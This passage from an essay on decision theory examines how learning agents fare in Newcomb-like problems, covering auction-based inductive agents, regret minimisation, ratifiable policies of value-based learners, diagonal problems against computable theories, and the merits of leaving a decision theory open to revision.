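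Another hypothesis recommends the opaque box and promises a reward of 1. The agent has to keep testing this hypothesis too, but each test pays nothing and adds 1 to the shortfall, so the agent may keep rejecting it. This holds even though the opaque box contains $2,000 on every day the agent leaves it alone.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in each round. A hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its savings if they are smaller. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the option and receives the reward. Every hypothesis gets a small allowance in each round. Suppose our two hypotheses are the only ones, and the one that recommends the opaque box gets an allowance of 1/*n* in round *n*. It has to save about 1/2 to outbid the other, and it loses all of that when it wins. Because its allowance shrinks, the gaps between its wins grow, and it wins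 only about 30 of the first million rounds.

The same reasoning gives a general guarantee. Suppose that in every round, some option pays at least a certain amount if the agent takes it, and that the hypotheses have enough computing time to identify the option and the amount. The agent then earns at least that much on average in the long run. In the Adversarial Offer, declining guarantees $0, so the agent learns not to lose money. In Newcomb's problem, it learns to take one box. In D(T), it learns to get $1,000, although a visitor who takes the other box usually gets $2,000.

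The guarantee allows the agent to behave badly for any finite number of rounds, so it provides no guidance for someone who will face D(T) only once. It also doesn't fully determine how such agents play against each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two of them can learn to cooperate, but the conditions don't require them to.

### Why not minimise regret?

Researchers who study learning more often require low regret. Regret is the difference between what the agent earned and what it would have earned by following the best of the alternatives considered. A good learner's average regret should shrink to zero. In D(T), an agent that chooses by a fixed method always leaves behind the box with $1,000 more, so its regret is $1,000 every day, whatever it learns. Low regret becomes possible if the agent can choose by tossing coins whose results the preparer can't predict.

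Oesterheld and colleagues don't want to require coin-tossing, partly because minimising regret can mean earning less. In one of their examples, the agent takes option 1 with probability *p*. Option 1 pays 1/4 + *p*/2 thousand dollars, and option 2 pays *p*/4 thousand dollars more.

| The agent always takes | Option 1 pays | Option 2 pays | The agent earns | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| option 1 | $750 | $1,000 | $750 | $250 |
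| option 2 | $250 | $250 | $250 | $0 |

An agent that wants to minimize regret takes option 2 and gives up $500. Its regret is zero because it has made both options equally poor. A two-boxer may still defend option 2 because that option never pays less than option 1, but it's hard to see why anyone should want low regret for its own sake if it means giving up $500.

### Learners that can't settle down

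The agents that programmers build usually learn more simply. They keep a running estimate of the value of each option, take the option with the highest estimate most of the time, and occasionally try the others. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what these value-based learners do when their rewards depend both on the option they take and on their policy, meaning the probabilities with which they take each option. One of their examples is a self-driving car that always gives way. Driving carefully is safe if other drivers don't know the car's habits, but once they do, they cut in front of it.

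Their main theorem assumes that the probability of the learner taking an option with the highest estimate approaches 1, and that if the learner's policy settles down, its estimates become accurate for that policy. Under these assumptions, any policy the learner settles on is ratifiable, meaning that every option it still uses has the highest expected reward, given that the learner follows that policy. If another option were better, the learner would eventually discover this by trying it and would change its policy.

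A ratifiable policy may be a poor one. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the probability *p* that the learner takes one box. Taking one box is worth 10*p*, and taking both is worth 10*p* + 5. A learner that always took one box would earn 10, but only two-boxing is ratifiable, so a learner whose policy converges ends up earning 5.

The inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues learned to take one box, but their predictor responds to each choice. Here the predictor responds to the agent's habit, so when a habitual two-boxer tries taking one box as an experiment, the box is almost certainly empty. If the predictor foresaw the experiment, a value-based learner could also discover that taking one box pays more.

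We can give D(T) to a value-based learner by letting the preparer read its policy each morning. Suppose the preparer leaves the opaque box empty if the learner will take it with probability at least 1/2, and otherwise puts $2,000 in it. No policy is ratifiable, because the learner should always take the box if it's full and never take it if it's empty.

The learner therefore can't settle on one box, but it doesn't do badly. While it favours the transparent box, the opaque one is full, so when it occasionally tries the opaque box, it finds $2,000 and raises its estimate for that box above $1,000. It then favours the opaque box and finds it empty, which usually brings the estimate down again within a round or two. If it experiments with the opaque box about once in a hundred rounds, it takes the transparent box about 98 per cent of the time and averages about $1,000 a round.

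Bell and colleagues prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if small changes in the policy make only small changes in the rewards. The preparer's rule breaks this condition, because the contents of the opaque box drop from $2,000 to nothing when the learner's probability *p* of taking it reaches 1/2. The change becomes gradual if the preparer instead runs the learner once and leaves the box empty if the learner takes it in that run. The box is then worth $2,000 × (1 − *p*) on average.

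| Probability of taking the opaque box | Average value of the opaque box | Learner's average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| 1/4 | $1,500 | $1,125 |
| 1/2 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1 | $0 | $0 |

The only ratifiable probability of taking the opaque box is 1/2, because the two boxes are then equally good. A rival facing the same boxes also averages $1,000, so no rival does better than the learner. The learner would earn more if it took the opaque box with probability 1/4, but it can't keep that probability, because the opaque box would look $500 better than the transparent one and the learner would start taking it more often.

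Even when a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may not reach it. Bell and colleagues describe a problem with three options in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose uniformly at random, but a learner that gets close to this policy tends to move away again. They prove that a large class of learners never settles on it. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that chooses with the learner's own probabilities, where the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. The learners kept switching which move they favoured, and one type went through longer and longer cycles.

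A mixed policy can also depend on the options being exactly equal in value. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* discusses an earlier result about matching pennies with small random changes to the payoffs. Heads and tails are then almost never equal in value, so rational players don't randomise, and they don't learn to predict each other. The paper's agents avoid this result because they consider only countably many possibilities and give each a positive probability from the start.

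Another response is to compare whole policies instead of single options. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the theorem about ratifiable policies as a reason to do this. Its agents choose the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across a range of possible environments, much as the cautious buyer judged each box by the worst of several sets of probabilities. In the gradual version of D(T), an agent that knows the rule and compares policies can choose a probability of 1/4 and keep to it, because it doesn't go on to ask which box looks better given that policy.

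### Doing well in the problems that come up

Perhaps we should worry less about what a theory does in every conceivable problem. Contributors to the forum suggested looking for the theory that makes the best trade-offs over the problems that people, or the machines they build, will actually face. We can state this exactly. If problem *i* comes up with probability *wᵢ*, a theory's score is

Σ *wᵢ* × (its followers' average payoff in problem *i*).

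This standard can rank two theories even when each beats the other on some problem. Suppose the only problems are D(Always Transparent) and D(Always Opaque), and the first comes up with probability *w*. Always Transparent then scores $1,000 and Always Opaque scores 2,000*w* dollars, so Always Opaque is better if *w* is more than 1/2.

If there are only finitely many problems of this kind, some theory gets the highest possible score, because a theory can list the fuller box in each one. None of these problems can be the diagonal problem built against that theory, because it takes the fuller box in all of them and no theory reliably does that in its own diagonal problem. One contributor made a similar argument for a theory that first identifies the kind of problem it faces and then uses whichever theory works best there.

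But suppose that the diagonal problem of every computable theory comes up with some positive probability, however small. Then we can raise any computable theory's score slightly by adding an exception for its own diagonal problem, so no computable theory has the highest score. We can still get as close as we like to the highest conceivable score by listing the right answers to enough of the most probable problems and ignoring the rest. If the ignored problems have a total probability of one in a million and no more than $2,000 is at stake in any of them, ignoring them costs at most a fifth of a cent on average. This seems to me the most useful result that survives the argument, since falling short by a fifth of a cent is hardly a reason to reject a theory.

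The probabilities are hard to find, and they may depend on the theory we choose. If many people followed CDT and sellers could predict them, we should expect more Adversarial Offers. The score should then use the probabilities that would hold if people followed the theory we are evaluating. If every theory would then face its own diagonal problem equally often, we return to the comparison in which no theory beats one that reliably gets $1,000.

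### Leaving the theory open to revision

We know little about which problems will come up, and may know more later. The contributor who preferred to look at actual problems took this as a reason not to let one formal theory settle all our future decisions. We should instead make sure that we, and any agents we build, can keep reasoning about decision theory as philosophers do now.

This has some merit. Each exception we added to T₀ improved it, and someone who had promised to follow T₀ forever could not have added any. If the preparer filled the boxes using last year's theory, a person who has since revised it can take the fuller box.

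But revising a theory doesn't escape the diagonal argument if a program can carry out the revision. "Follow T, but change it whenever the following procedure recommends a change" is a computable decision theory, so it has its own diagonal problem. Revision escapes the argument only if the preparer can't work out the changes in advance. Human reflection may be unpredictable in this way in practice, whether or not a program could in principle reproduce it.

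Being hard to predict also has a disadvantage. Parfit's driver takes a greater risk with a passenger who might reconsider their decision theory on the way home, and decide that paying is pointless once they are safe, than with one who has settled the matter. So it may be wise to keep a decision theory open to revision but rule out some revisions in advance. Anyone who does this has to choose which revisions to rule out before knowing all the problems they will face.
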